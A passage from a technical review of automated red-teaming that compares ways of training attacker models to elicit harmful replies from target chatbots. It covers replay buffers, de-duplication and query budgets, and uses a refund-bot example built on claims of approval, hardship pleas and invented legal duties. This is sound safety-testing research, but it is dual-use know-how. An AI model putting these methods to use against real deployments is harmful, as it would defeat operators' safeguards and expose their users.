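Lee and colleagues also used the attacks to make Gemma-2b-it safer. For each of the six attackers, they paired 1,024 attacks with refusals and trained a copy of the target on the pairs. They then tested every copy against every attacker.

The two-stage attacker succeeded 81% to 92% of the time against the five copies trained on other attackers' messages, but only 3.75% of the time against the copy trained on its own messages. That copy also resisted the other attackers. The untrained model that had seen examples succeeded 1.68% of the time against it, compared with 18.31% against the original target. This comparison is the most useful in the experiment because it shows resistance to attacks from a source outside the training data.

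The contrast with the other copies is less impressive than it looks, because training changed them very little. The GFlowNet-only attacker still succeeded 11.13% of the time against the copy trained on its messages, compared with 11.57% before training. Nearly nine in ten of those training messages had not worked, so the target was mostly learning to refuse requests it already handled safely. The comparison is therefore between one set of effective, varied attacks and five sets that were mostly ineffective or, for REINFORCE, nearly identical. A tester would want to compare the two-stage attacks with an equally successful but less varied set, and none of the six attackers provides one.

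### Which differences changed together

REINFORCE, which is also on-policy, succeeded 98% of the time on the same target where the PPO attacker scored zero, so on-policy learning alone can't explain PPO's failure. The novelty reward or the PPO settings are more likely causes. Zhao and colleagues found that a novelty weight suited to an easy target can overwhelm the success reward on a hard one. Yun and colleagues later got much better results from PPO with a novelty reward, using a larger attacker.

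The GFlowNet attacker differed from the on-policy attackers in its loss, its replay buffer and its varied sampling temperature. The rewards also differed, because the GFlowNet attacker's score used logarithms and the PPO attacker's included novelty. In theory, the loss should matter least, because on attacks newly sampled from the attacker, its average update has the same direction as that of reinforcement learning with the same reward and KL penalty. Replay and varied temperature are more likely to explain any advantage, but no run in the comparison tested either one separately.

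The following control runs would separate these effects. Each pair should use the same number of queries to the target:

| Run | Compared with | What a difference would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance on fresh attacks at normal temperature | Policy gradient with the same reward and KL penalty | Effect of the loss and its optimisation |
| Trajectory balance with a buffer, normal temperature | The same without a buffer | Effect of replay |
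| Trajectory balance on fresh attacks, varied temperature | The same at normal temperature | Effect of tempering |
| REINFORCE or PPO with a log of all attacks, then supervised stage | GFlowNet, then supervised stage | Whether off-policy training collects better examples |
| Supervised stage on successes from an untrained model | GFlowNet, then supervised stage | Whether reinforcement learning is needed at all |

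Attacks from the untrained model prompted with examples succeeded 8.13% of the time on Llama-2-7b-chat. At that rate, collecting the 9,021 attacks that the GFlowNet run supplied would take about 111,000 messages, if every success passed the filter. Reinforcement learning needs many messages too. If simple sampling produced an equally good collection with a similar number of queries, the choice between PPO and trajectory balance would hardly matter for this purpose.

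Attacker size is a further limitation. The smallest GPT-2 writes poorly and may be unable to produce attacks that depend on a long or consistent story. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with Llama-3.2-1B in one test against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two-stage attacker's success rate rose from 81% to 93%, and its mean cosine distance stayed at 0.83. A larger model might help PPO even more, since PPO would start with a better chance of finding an attack that works.

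### GFlowNet attackers can collapse too

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, found severe mode collapse in a GFlowNet attacker of the same design, trained with a replay buffer. Their attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B, more than ten times the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the target was the version of the same model tuned to follow instructions. Each attacker wrote 1,024 attacks. To count distinct ones, the researchers grouped the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted the groups, which they call unique attacks. The table gives averages over three runs:

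| Attacker | Attack success rate | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown examples | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet (trajectory balance) | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

PPO and the plain GFlowNet had almost the same success rate, so their diversity is easier to compare than in the earlier experiment. The GFlowNet found about six times as many unique attacks as PPO, but its output was still extremely repetitive. Its 1,024 attacks used a vocabulary of only 78 words on average, and their Self-BLEU was 0.98 out of a possible 1.

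The opposite happened on Gemma-2b-it, where the GFlowNet attacker wrote varied prompts that seldom succeeded. The sweep over β produced both failures with the same algorithm, so a comparison at a single value of β can make GFlowNet training appear either to prevent mode collapse or to suffer from it.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy rewards and to the estimate of Z, the constant in the trajectory balance loss that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is a sum over all possible messages, but training estimates it from a tiny sample of them. In a separate test on generating molecules, training with trajectory balance converged when the estimate of Z started at 10 but not when it started at 0. The judge adds to the noise in the rewards, for example by often giving gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 to 0.3. If the target rarely produces toxic replies, gibberish can then be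 the highest-reward output that the attacker has found.

### A loss without Z

Stable-GFlowNet compares attacks with one another in pairs. At the optimum, p_θ(x) = R(x)/Z for every message, so Z cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities. The loss penalises departures from that ratio:

L(x₁, x₂) = [log (p_θ(x₁) / p_θ(x₂)) − log (R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

If one message has twice the score of another, the attacker should be twice as likely to write it. The loss for a pair is (f(x₁) − f(x₂))², where f(x) = log p_θ(x) − log R(x). It is zero for all pairs only if f is constant, which makes p_θ proportional to R. The optimum is therefore the same as for trajectory balance with the same score. The program computes the loss for all pairs in a batch, which adds almost no computing time because it still runs each message through the models only once.

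The pairwise loss is a variant of a method described earlier. For N messages with average f̄,

Σ_{i<j} (fᵢ − fⱼ)² = N Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

so adding up all the pairs gives the variance of f times a constant. VarGrad, which estimates Z from the batch, minimises the same variance. In the refund example with an untrained attacker and β = 0.1, f is −5 for a plea of hardship and −9 for each of the other two messages. The three pairs give 16 + 16 + 0 = 32. The average is −7.67, and the formula on the right gives 3 × (7.11 + 1.78 + 1.78), which is also 32.

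Kwon and colleagues' own ablation agrees with the algebra. They kept the rest of the set-up fixed and changed only the loss:

| Loss | Unique attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with learned Z | 67 | 85.8% |
| Distance from the batch mean | 106 | 91.4% |
| Distance from the batch median | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise with masking of small differences | 121 | 92.2% |

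Every method that avoids learning Z found over 50% more unique attacks than ordinary trajectory balance, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise form has no advantage by itself. The batch-mean and pairwise losses are the same apart from a constant factor, yet their success rates differ by more than eight percentage points. That gap must come from chance or from the size of the training steps, so other small differences in the table may not reflect real differences between the methods either.

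### Masking noisy rewards

The pairwise form does allow one addition. If two attacks have nearly the same score, the difference between them may be nothing but noise, so Stable-GFlowNet ignores any pair for which

|log R(x₁) − log R(x₂)| ≤ σ

With σ = 0.5, the program skips a pair of attacks scored 0.9 and 0.6, because their logarithms differ by only 0.41, and uses a pair scored 0.9 and 0.4, whose logarithms differ by 0.81. Kwon and colleagues prove that skipping pairs leaves the optimum unchanged if a chain of usable pairs connects every attack to every other. For example, the attacks scored 0.9 and 0.6 can each form a usable pair with one scored 0.2, which fixes their shares relative to each other. In a test on a 16 × 16 grid with four peaks and noisy rewards, training converged faster with moderate masking, but with σ above 3 the usable pairs no longer formed a connected chain and the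 model no longer learned the right distribution.

The mask removes small errors but not large ones. If the judge scores a harmless reply 0.9 instead of 0.1, that attack's score differs sharply from those of other failed attacks, so the attack keeps its full influence.

The measured benefit of masking is also uncertain. In the ablation, masking raised the number of unique attacks from 108 to 121. But the complete method scored 107 in another of Kwon and colleagues' analyses and averaged 134 in the main comparison, so its results vary by more than the apparent gain from masking.

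### The effect of the fluency filter

Stable-GFlowNet also changes how training keeps messages readable. Lee and colleagues multiplied the score by the message's probability under the reference model. Kwon and colleagues instead average the log-probabilities of the seven tokens that are least likely under the reference model. If the average falls below a cutoff, the message counts as gibberish and gets practically no reward. Otherwise, it keeps the judge's score. Using only a few tokens prevents the filter from penalising a message for being long, and averaging over seven allows for an unusual name or rare word.

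This filter changes the optimum. A score that includes the reference probability keeps the reference model's rare strategies rare. With a simple cutoff, the optimum gives two equally successful messages the same probability. Kwon and colleagues counted the unique attacks for each combination of score and loss:

| Score | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
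| Multiplied by reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Cutoff on the whole message's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Cutoff on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the reference probability with the seven-token cutoff multiplied the number of unique attacks by about five under either loss. Replacing trajectory balance with the pairwise loss multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.6, depending on the score. Most of the improvement over the earlier GFlowNet attacker therefore came from targeting a broader distribution rather than from approximating that distribution more stably. A PPO or GRPO attacker could also use the cutoff in place of a KL penalty, with an entropy bonus to keep its output varied, but the comparison with PPO didn't include such an attacker.

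The first row of the table shows that an attacker with a good loss can still fail if its reward is poor. Without a readability constraint, both GFlowNet attackers drifted into gibberish and found no successful attacks.

### How varied the attacks were

Stable-GFlowNet also leads the plain GFlowNet on other measures. With two different clustering methods, it found 4.5 to 6 times as many groups of successful attacks. When a safety classifier not used in training judged the replies, Stable-GFlowNet had a 94% success rate and 107 unique attacks, compared with 91% and 15 for the plain GFlowNet. Its attacks also covered seven categories of harm instead of four, although violent crime was the dominant category for every attacker.

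These measures mainly capture the content requested in the attacks. All six Stable-GFlowNet attacks that Kwon and colleagues print to compare the methods are requests for a catchy slogan, name or title for a disreputable business or scheme. They would fall into several groups by topic, but all use the same strategy, presenting the request as a light creative task. Six samples are too few to establish how many strategies the attacker used, and a count of 134 groups doesn't establish it either.

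The researchers also sent the attacks to four targets that the attacker had not trained against. Stable-GFlowNet had between 35 and 90 unique successes on each, and the plain GFlowNet had between 3 and 6. The untrained model with examples did surprisingly well, with 78 unique successes on gpt-oss-20B, compared with 90 for Stable-GFlowNet, and 24 on Gemma3-4B, compared with 35. Training gave Stable-GFlowNet a large advantage over the untrained model on the target it was trained against, but on only some of the other four.

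In a safety-tuning test like that of Lee and colleagues, Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time against a target trained on the plain GFlowNet's attacks. The plain GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time against a target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. Both sets contained mostly successful attacks, so this result is better evidence for the value of variety than the Gemma-2b-it comparison, where most of the rival sets contained few successful attacks.

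### The missing comparison with GRPO

No published experiment appears to have trained a GRPO attacker and a GFlowNet attacker on the same target with the same number of queries. Kwon and colleagues include Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter attacker that its developers trained with GRPO against eight other models. It succeeded 7.4% of the time, and nearly every success was unique. But Kwon and colleagues used it as published, without training it on their target, so its low success rate isn't evidence against GRPO. They describe it as a robust baseline, not a direct comparison.

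Studies of GRPO attackers leave the same gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared theirs with untrained models, models whose safety training others had removed, and another trained attacker, SEMA. Tava measured how much GRPO attackers narrowed relative to their untrained versions. Yun and colleagues gave each reinforcement-learning method the same number of reward queries, but their on-policy methods were REINFORCE and PPO.

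A fair test would not be hard to design, because GRPO already samples a group of attacks for each goal, and a batch estimate of Z needs the same kind of group. Researchers could keep the goals, groups, judge, reward and reference model the same and change only the update formula, then add a replay buffer in a separate run. They would have to count every answer from the target as a query, including the repeated replies that Lee and colleagues used to reduce noise. With five replies per message, the 36,864 queries in one of Tava's training runs would cover only about 7,400 attacks.

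## Experiments on replay buffers and de-duplication

The designer of an attacker's replay buffer decides which attacks to store, which to merge, how to sample them for training, and which to drop when the buffer is full. Each choice changes the mix of attacks that the attacker learns from, and a bad mix can cause the mode collapse that the buffer was supposed to prevent.

### Drawing and dropping attacks

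*Uniform sampling* gives each of N stored attacks the same probability, 1/N. *Recency-based sampling* draws only from the newest entries, which are closest to what the current attacker would write. *Reward-based sampling* favours entries with high rewards, for example by drawing entry i with probability

P(i) = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where rᵢ is the stored reward. A smaller τ concentrates the draws on the highest rewards.

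Favouring high-reward attacks makes sense when successes are rare. If only 20 of 10,000 stored attacks on the refund bot worked, a uniform batch of 128 would contain a success about one time in four. But a program that draws only high-reward attacks creates a feedback loop. If the attacker trains on claims of a manager's approval, it writes more of them, and these enter the store with high rewards, so the next batch contains even more. The program also replays judge errors, such as an attack that got a harmless reply which the judge mistakenly scored 0.99. It leaves out failures, which would teach the attacker what to write less often.

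The rule for dropping entries can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues' buffer drops the attack with the lowest reward. Suppose a full buffer contains 70 pleas of hardship that work half the time, and the attacker keeps writing claims of approval that work 90% of the time. Each new claim replaces a plea, and after 70 claims no pleas remain. Dropping the oldest entry avoids this bias but eventually deletes an attack that the attacker found once and never wrote again.

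### A store with 900 near-copies

Suppose the store holds 1,000 successful attacks on the refund bot. Of these, 900 are near-copies of one message claiming approval, 70 are distinct pleas of hardship, and 30 are distinct invented legal duties. The stored reward is each message's success rate, which is 0.5 for the pleas and 0.9 for the rest. Merging the near-copies into one entry leaves 101 entries. The table gives each kind's share of the draws, with τ = 0.1 for reward-based sampling:

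| Kind of message | Uniform, before merging | Uniform, after | Reward-based, before | Reward-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed approval | 90.0% | 1.0% | 96.6% | 3.1% |
| Plea of hardship | 7.0% | 69.3% | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Invented legal duty | 3.0% | 29.7% | 3.2% | 92.9% |

Merging the near-copies reduces the expected share of uniformly sampled batches of 16 with no legal-duty attacks from 61% to less than 1%. However, it makes claimed-approval attacks too rare, at only 1% of draws, even though they are one of the two most reliable kinds. This does little harm if each batch also includes fresh attacks, since the attacker still writes plenty of claimed-approval attacks. Otherwise, the program could keep ten of the near-copies, which would raise their share to 9%, or choose a kind of attack first and then an entry of that kind.

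Merging duplicates also doesn't correct the skew caused by a steep reward rule. Pleas of hardship make up 69% of the entries after merging but only 4% of the reward-based draws.

### Searchers and a trainer with a shared buffer

Bartoldson and colleagues presented Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony (TBA) at NeurIPS 2025. Most training loops alternate between writing attacks and learning from them. Writing is slow because a model produces one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished message at once. TBA runs the two steps in parallel on separate GPUs.

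Several *searchers* each hold a copy of the attacker. They write attacks, obtain the target's replies and the judge's scores, and store each result with the number of the training update at which they last received weights. Meanwhile, a single *trainer* draws attacks from a shared buffer and updates the attacker with the trajectory balance loss. Every k updates, the searchers add their new attacks to the shared buffer and receive the current weights.

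The trainer takes a fraction m of its draws only from attacks that arrived at the latest exchange. These can be up to 2k − 1 updates old, because an attack may wait almost k updates to enter the buffer and then counts as recent for another k. The trainer takes the other draws from the whole buffer, using reward-based rules to select attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues mix the two because they expect that focusing only on high rewards would cause mode collapse. In their red-teaming runs, k was 10 and m was 0.5 or 0.6, so at least half the training data was at most 19 updates old.

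When a searcher writes a message that is already in the buffer, TBA keeps only the newest version. This removes exact duplicates, but a claim that replaces "manager" with "supervisor" still gets its own entry, so TBA would store all 900 near-copies in the example. Keeping the newest version also updates the reward, although averaging the old and new scores would reduce noise if the target hasn't changed. When the buffer is full, TBA drops the oldest entries, so an attack stays in the buffer as long as searchers keep producing it and is eventually dropped after they stop.

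The red-teaming tests used two pairs of models from Lee and colleagues. A GPT-2 attacker faced a version of GPT-2 tuned to follow instructions, and a Llama-3.2-1B attacker faced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each TBA run made 5,000 updates on 128 attacks each. For the baseline, which alternates between writing and training on one GPU, Bartoldson and colleagues took the success and diversity figures from Lee and colleagues and timed the code themselves:

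| Attacker and method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Attack success rate | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, baseline | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, TBA, 2 searchers | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 94.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, TBA, 14 searchers | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 96.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2, TBA, 62 searchers | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6% | 0.49 |
| Llama, baseline | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 100.0% | 0.32 |
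| Llama, TBA, buffer of 130,000 | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 98.1% | 0.35 |
| Llama, TBA, buffer of 150,000 | 8 | 5.7 | 46 | 94.8% | 0.37 |

In its fastest runs, TBA finished about seven times sooner with both the GPT-2 and Llama attackers. With GPT-2 and only two searchers, it also used fewer GPU-hours. With Llama it used more GPU-hours, so the speed-up came entirely from the extra hardware.

The diversity results are weaker. Bartoldson and colleagues describe varied replay as a way to prevent mode collapse, but every GPT-2 attacker trained with TBA produced less diverse attacks than the baseline. TBA uses a larger buffer than the baseline, follows a different rule for dropping attacks, favors recent attacks, and generates attacks in parallel with training. Any of these differences could explain the lower diversity.

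Going from 2 to 62 searchers improved both success and diversity, though diversity recovered less than a third of the gap to the baseline. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that more searchers explore more of the space of possible attacks. However, nothing directs the searchers to different regions, and each one sends its own queries, so the gain may simply come from trying more attacks. Training also slowed as searchers were added, which Bartoldson and colleagues attribute to inefficient communication with the buffer.

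The Llama attackers were slightly more diverse than their baseline but succeeded slightly less often. Bartoldson and colleagues credit the larger buffer for the extra diversity in the last row, because it retains older attacks. But that run also used m = 0.5 instead of 0.6, which made its trainer draw older attacks more often, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

None of these tests included the supervised stage that Lee and colleagues add after reinforcement learning. With that stage, the same pair of Llama models reached a mean cosine distance of 0.83. Diversity may therefore depend more on what a developer does with the stored attacks after training than on how the trainer samples them.

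The clearest test of m comes from a different task, in which a small language model learned to summarise online posts. Its summaries won 67% of comparisons at m = 0.4, 82% at m = 0.5 and 80% at m = 0.6. Even with a loss designed for old data, the model needed a substantial share of recent examples to perform well.

### When the buffer itself causes collapse

Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, studied what they call *prefix collapse*, in which a model's outputs end differently but share nearly the same opening. They attribute it to a single reward for a finished text, which gives little information about which early words were good, and to a replay buffer that favours high rewards, which keeps reinforcing the few openings it already holds.

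They propose a separate remedy for each. The first, RapTB, adds a second term to the trajectory balance loss. It scores each opening as if the text had stopped there, then gives the opening credit for the best scores that appear later in the same text. The second, SubM, rebuilds the buffer after every update. From the old buffer and the new batch together, called G, it selects the set S of fixed size that scores highest on

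f(S) = Σ_{x∈S} q(x) + λ₁ Σ_{v∈G} max_{x∈S} sim(v, x) + λ₂ Σ_b α_b log(1 + c_b)

The first term adds up the quality q of the selected texts. The second measures how well S represents G by finding the selected text closest to each candidate v. The third rewards a spread of lengths, where c_b is the number of selected texts in length band b and α_b is the weight of that band. In the refund example, the first claim of approval represents most of the other 899, so a second adds little. The first claim of a legal duty adds more because nothing like it is in S yet. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity, and it lets a simple step-by-step selection come close to the best possible set. Each selection took about 10 milliseconds.

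One test asked Llama-3.2-1B to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. There are about 6,400 correct answers, so the researchers could measure coverage directly. The table gives the number of different correct expressions found:

| How the buffer worked | Trajectory balance | RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured high rewards, standard version | 5 | 247 |
| Favoured high rewards, alternative version | 104 | 129 |
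| SubM | 642 | 1,337 |
| Drew from a full list of correct answers | 5,198 | 5,221 |

Over 99% of the expressions in the first three rows were correct, so the accuracy score did not reveal the collapse to five. Replacing the standard buffer with SubM helped more than replacing the loss (642 against 247), and replacing both helped most. With a full list of answers, the two losses performed almost equally well. The buffer's contents therefore caused most of the missing variety, although nobody has a full list of attacks to draw from.

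The experiment isolates the effect of the buffer better than any red-teaming study, but its rewards were exact and its target never changed. Using RapTB on an attacker would also take many queries, because scoring every opening of a 50-token message could take 50. SubM needs no extra queries, but it measures the similarity of texts by their shared runs of words, so it could fill the buffer with many rewordings of one strategy.

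*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) organises the buffer by strategy instead. Its method, QDRT, sorts attacks into cells defined by 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, such as role play, emotional manipulation and pretending to be an authority. A new attack competes only with others in its cell, so attacks that claim approval can't replace attacks that plead hardship. For replay, the program first chooses a cell and then draws an attack from it, favouring those with high rewards.

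Wang, Xue and colleagues report that this buffer balances quality and diversity better than an ordinary one. The full method covered about 28% more cells than earlier methods, but it also trained four attackers and rewarded each for producing its assigned styles, so the gain can't be credited to the buffer alone. The method also depends on a language model to label the styles, and a cell can still fill with near-copies.

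### De-duplication in storage, training and counting

De-duplication can remove near-copies from the replay buffer, from a single training batch or from the final list of findings. Removing them from the buffer changes what the attacker trains on for many updates, while removing them from a batch affects only one update. De-duplicating the list of findings doesn't affect the attacker, but it can change which attacker appears better.

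*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026), from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, removes near-copies from each batch before training on it. Its attacker tests guardrails, the filters that screen what users send to a financial chatbot and what it replies. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of four goals. After scoring, a "select and de-duplicate" step discards attacks whose scoring failed, groups that are too small, and groups whose rewards are nearly identical. It then removes near-copies with MinHash, a fast method for estimating how many short runs of words or characters two texts share. The attacker makes one GRPO-style update on the remaining attacks and starts the next round with fresh ones, so the loop has no replay buffer.

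De-duplication matters because the program calculates each attack's advantage from the attacks that remain. The advantage is (r − μ)/(σ + 0.1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the program generates 12 attacks on the refund bot. Eight succeed, of which seven are near-copies that claim approval and one cites a legal duty. The other four are distinct and fail. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 0.58, so the seven near-copies together outweigh the legal-duty attack, as in the earlier GRPO example. If the program merges the seven into one, two of the remaining six attacks are successes, each with an advantage of 1.17. The legal-duty attack then has the same weight as the approval attack, and twice the weight it had before.

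Liu and colleagues did not run the loop without de-duplication, so its effect on attack success or diversity is unknown. They acknowledge that de-duplication doesn't stop goals from recurring and that one successful tactic can still crowd out others. It can't detect reworded tactics, and it compares attacks only within a round, so the same claim of approval can appear in all 50 rounds.

Their study also gives a reason to check attacks before storing them, since a buffer would replay any judging errors repeatedly. One of the researchers reviewed 274 suspicious cases that the judge had scored as successful attacks and found that none had achieved the assigned goal. A second judge rejected 81% of these cases. Because only suspicious cases were reviewed, the results don't indicate how common such errors are.

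Kwon and colleagues de-duplicated their PPO attacker's successful attacks by merging those with an embedding similarity above 0.7. Only about three unique attacks remained, despite the attacker's 92% success rate.

### The similarity threshold

Any method of merging near-copies needs a threshold for how similar two attacks must be. The buffer of Lee and colleagues rejects a message that is too close to a stored one in wording or embedding. Wang, Xue and colleagues criticise this approach because the right distance is hard to choose. A loose threshold merges different attacks, and a strict one lets near-copies through.

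Sometimes no similarity threshold can merge paraphrases while keeping different strategies separate. Four messages from the earlier comparison of diversity measures are an example, with similarity measured as 1 minus the Jaccard distance between their words. "Please refund my late order because the manager approved it" and "Please refund my late order because the law requires it" share 8 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.67. "The manager already approved a refund for my late order" and "Your boss told me yesterday that I get money back" share none, a similarity of 0. Any threshold low enough to merge the second pair, whose messages use the same strategy, also merges the first pair, whose messages use different ones. Embedding similarity catches more paraphrases but can still merge different strategies.

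Two dissimilar messages can also end up in the same group if a third is close to both. For example, a message saying that the manager confirmed a legal duty may be close to both a claim of approval and an invented law. If the program links every pair above the similarity threshold, all three end up in one group. Comparing each new message only with the first member of a group limits this chaining, but then the result depends on the order of the messages.

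When Kwon and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for merging, the counts for most attackers soon levelled off, while those for the two GFlowNet attackers kept rising. The size of Stable-GFlowNet's lead therefore depends on the threshold, so counts at several thresholds are more informative than a count at one.

A tester can recount the findings with another threshold, but cannot recover a message that the program has deleted from the buffer unless a log preserves it. This favours a strict threshold for storage, so that only very close copies merge. To check whether two similar attacks in the final list are distinct, the developers could fix the bot against one and see whether the other still works. If it does, the attacks exploit different faults.

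### How much to replay

The most detailed comparison of replay rules for GRPO comes from mathematical reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, trained language models on 1,024 mathematics problems and added stored answers in the last of three passes. Each update used eight new answers per problem and, in the main tests, eight old ones. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

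| Replay rule | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Random answers | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| All stored answers | 23.8% | 41.5% |
| Most recent answers | 35.8% | 42.3% |
| Highest rewards | 28.4% | 43.6% |
| Widest spread of rewards | 29.4% | 36.5% |

Only replaying the most recent answers helped both models substantially. Replaying everything made the first model worse than no replay. As Li and colleagues increased the number of old answers, accuracy first rose and then fell. They suggest that too few old answers add little training signal, while too many add noise because the store is limited. Small differences in the table may not mean much, since plain GRPO scored only 17.4% with the first model in the paper's main comparison.

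Replay also reduced the problem of groups that provide no training signal because every answer gets the same reward. With Qwen3-1.7B, the share of useful updates rose from 31% to 46%, while computing time increased by about 15%. Accuracy was 43.6% when the advantages were calculated with separate averages for old and new answers, but 27.2% with a shared average. RePO also keeps GRPO's importance ratios, so it would do little to help an attacker relearn a strategy it had abandoned.

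Much less replay can be enough. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also on mathematics, added two correct answers from an earlier run to every 16 new ones. The model matched its previous best score on one competition benchmark after 135 updates instead of 380, not counting the earlier run that supplied the answers. Adding failed answers as well brought no measurable benefit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the huge variety of possible mistakes.

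For an attacker, these results suggest starting with a few replayed attacks per batch, most of them recent. The best number may differ between mathematics and red-teaming, because a mathematics problem needs only one correct answer, while red-teaming needs many different attacks.

### When stored rewards go out of date

Stored rewards can become outdated in red-teaming because the target can change, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem. Suppose the shop retrains the refund bot, and claims of approval now work 5% of the time instead of 90%. The buffer still holds the old reward of 0.9. Like a large judging error, this outdated reward inflates the message's weight under trajectory balance, by a factor of about 4,900 at β = 0.1.

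Fresh attacks only partly correct this. If half the training examples for the message carry the old reward and half the new one, the squared loss is lowest at their average, 0.475. The attacker then treats a message that works one time in twenty as if it worked almost half the time. Old failures can also mislead the attacker, because retraining may have made the target vulnerable to attacks that failed before.

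The simplest remedy for outdated rewards is to empty the buffer whenever the target changes, as Yun and colleagues do, but frequent changes leave little to reuse. In Tava's experiment, where the target was trained after every two attacker updates, such a buffer would never have held more than 3,072 attacks. TBA samples recent entries more often, which reduces the use of outdated rewards but doesn't prevent it, because its other draws can still include older entries. Labelling each entry with the version of the target that answered it would let the program exclude exactly the outdated rewards.

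The program can also keep the attacks and test them again on the new target. Retesting all 1,000 stored successes would take at least 1,000 queries, or 101 after merging the near-copies. But after merging, one message represents 900, so a single unlucky reply could make the whole group appear to have stopped working.

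## Evidence on query budgets

Claims about sample efficiency depend on counting the queries an attacker sends to the target, but many comparisons of attackers don't report these counts. Training time and final success rate can't replace them, because an attacker that trains in two days may send more queries than one that trains in five, and an attacker that rarely fails after training may have needed a million responses from the target during training.

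### What a training run costs

Suppose the shop's developers train an attacker with 30,000 attacks on the refund bot. The bot answers each attack three times because its replies vary, for a total of 90,000 queries. The developers then use another 6,000 test attacks, each answered once, to choose the best version of the attacker. The judge scores all 96,000 replies, and a gibberish filter checks the 30,000 training attacks. A paper could report this run as 30,000 attacks, 96,000 queries or, counting the filter's checks, 126,000 judge calls. None of these figures includes the number of attempts the finished attacker needs for each success, the tokens it writes or the computing time.

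Test attacks can add noticeably to the query total. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training attacks and another 5,824 (16% more) to track the attacker's progress. Many of the training attacks also went to waste. Tava recorded 110,592 attacks over three runs, and 82,240 of them carried a training signal, but the program trained on only 36,656 of those. The other 45,584 had each used a query and a verdict, and a replay buffer could have kept them for later, at least until the target's next training round.

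Queries can also differ in how much information they return. OpenAI limits the number of queries GPT-Red can send, but GPT-Red sometimes receives the full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities of the target's tokens. A tester who sees only the final reply may need more queries to learn as much.

### Training times and query counts

Lee, Kim and colleagues, who compared the GFlowNet attacker with REINFORCE and PPO, report how long each attacker took to train against Llama-2-7b-chat:

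| Attacker | Training time |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 5.3 days |
| PPO with novelty reward | 4.3 days |
| GFlowNet | 1.7 days |
| Supervised stage after GFlowNet | 2 hours |

These figures are training times, not query counts. Replay probably explains part of the difference, since the GFlowNet attacker drew about half its training examples from the buffer, and those needed no new replies. All else being equal, halving the number of new attacks could at most halve the training time, but the GFlowNet attacker was 2.5 times as fast as PPO and three times as fast as REINFORCE. Something else must also have differed, such as the number of updates or the number of replies per attack.

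The GFlowNet attacker used roughly 1.6 million target queries, estimated from the settings in the appendix. It trained for 5,000 updates on 128 examples each, or 640,000 examples. About 320,000 of these were new attacks, and the target answered each one five times. The appendix doesn't give the same settings for REINFORCE or PPO, so it is unclear which attacker used the fewest queries.

This estimate also casts doubt on whether the GFlowNet stage is an efficient way to collect attacks. Only about 3% of the new attacks passed the filter, whereas the untrained model shown examples might have produced as many successes from about 111,000 attacks. The estimate is rough because the filter required a toxicity score of 0.7, while the success rate counts anything above 0.5. Still, the untrained model could match the GFlowNet attacker's yield even if the filter removed almost two thirds of its successes.

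Parallel computing further weakens the link between running time and query count. An attacker that sends the refund bot 1,000 messages an hour for 40 hours uses 40,000 queries. Ten copies running in parallel at the same rate finish in six hours but use 60,000. The asynchronous system of Bartoldson and colleagues saves time this way.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small model to talk a larger AI agent into misusing its tools, for example by revealing private records. Training took 39 hours on four GPUs and ran for 460 updates with 256 conversations each, or 117,760 conversations. More GPUs would have shortened the training time but not reduced the number of conversations. The conversation total excludes an earlier step, in which the researchers tried an untrained attacker 100 times per task to find tasks of suitable difficulty. For the full pool of 575 tasks,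 that would add 57,500 conversations.

| Training run | New attacks | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tava, GRPO | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Lee, Kim and colleagues, GFlowNet | about 320,000 | about 1.6 million |
| Nellessen and Kachman | 117,760 conversations | more if a conversation had several turns |

The table doesn't rank the algorithms because the targets, goals and attackers differ. Ranking them would require testing them on one target with equal query budgets. Yun and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning methods the same number of reward queries, but most of the comparisons described so far fix the number of updates or report only the final attacker.

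### Search that trains no attacker

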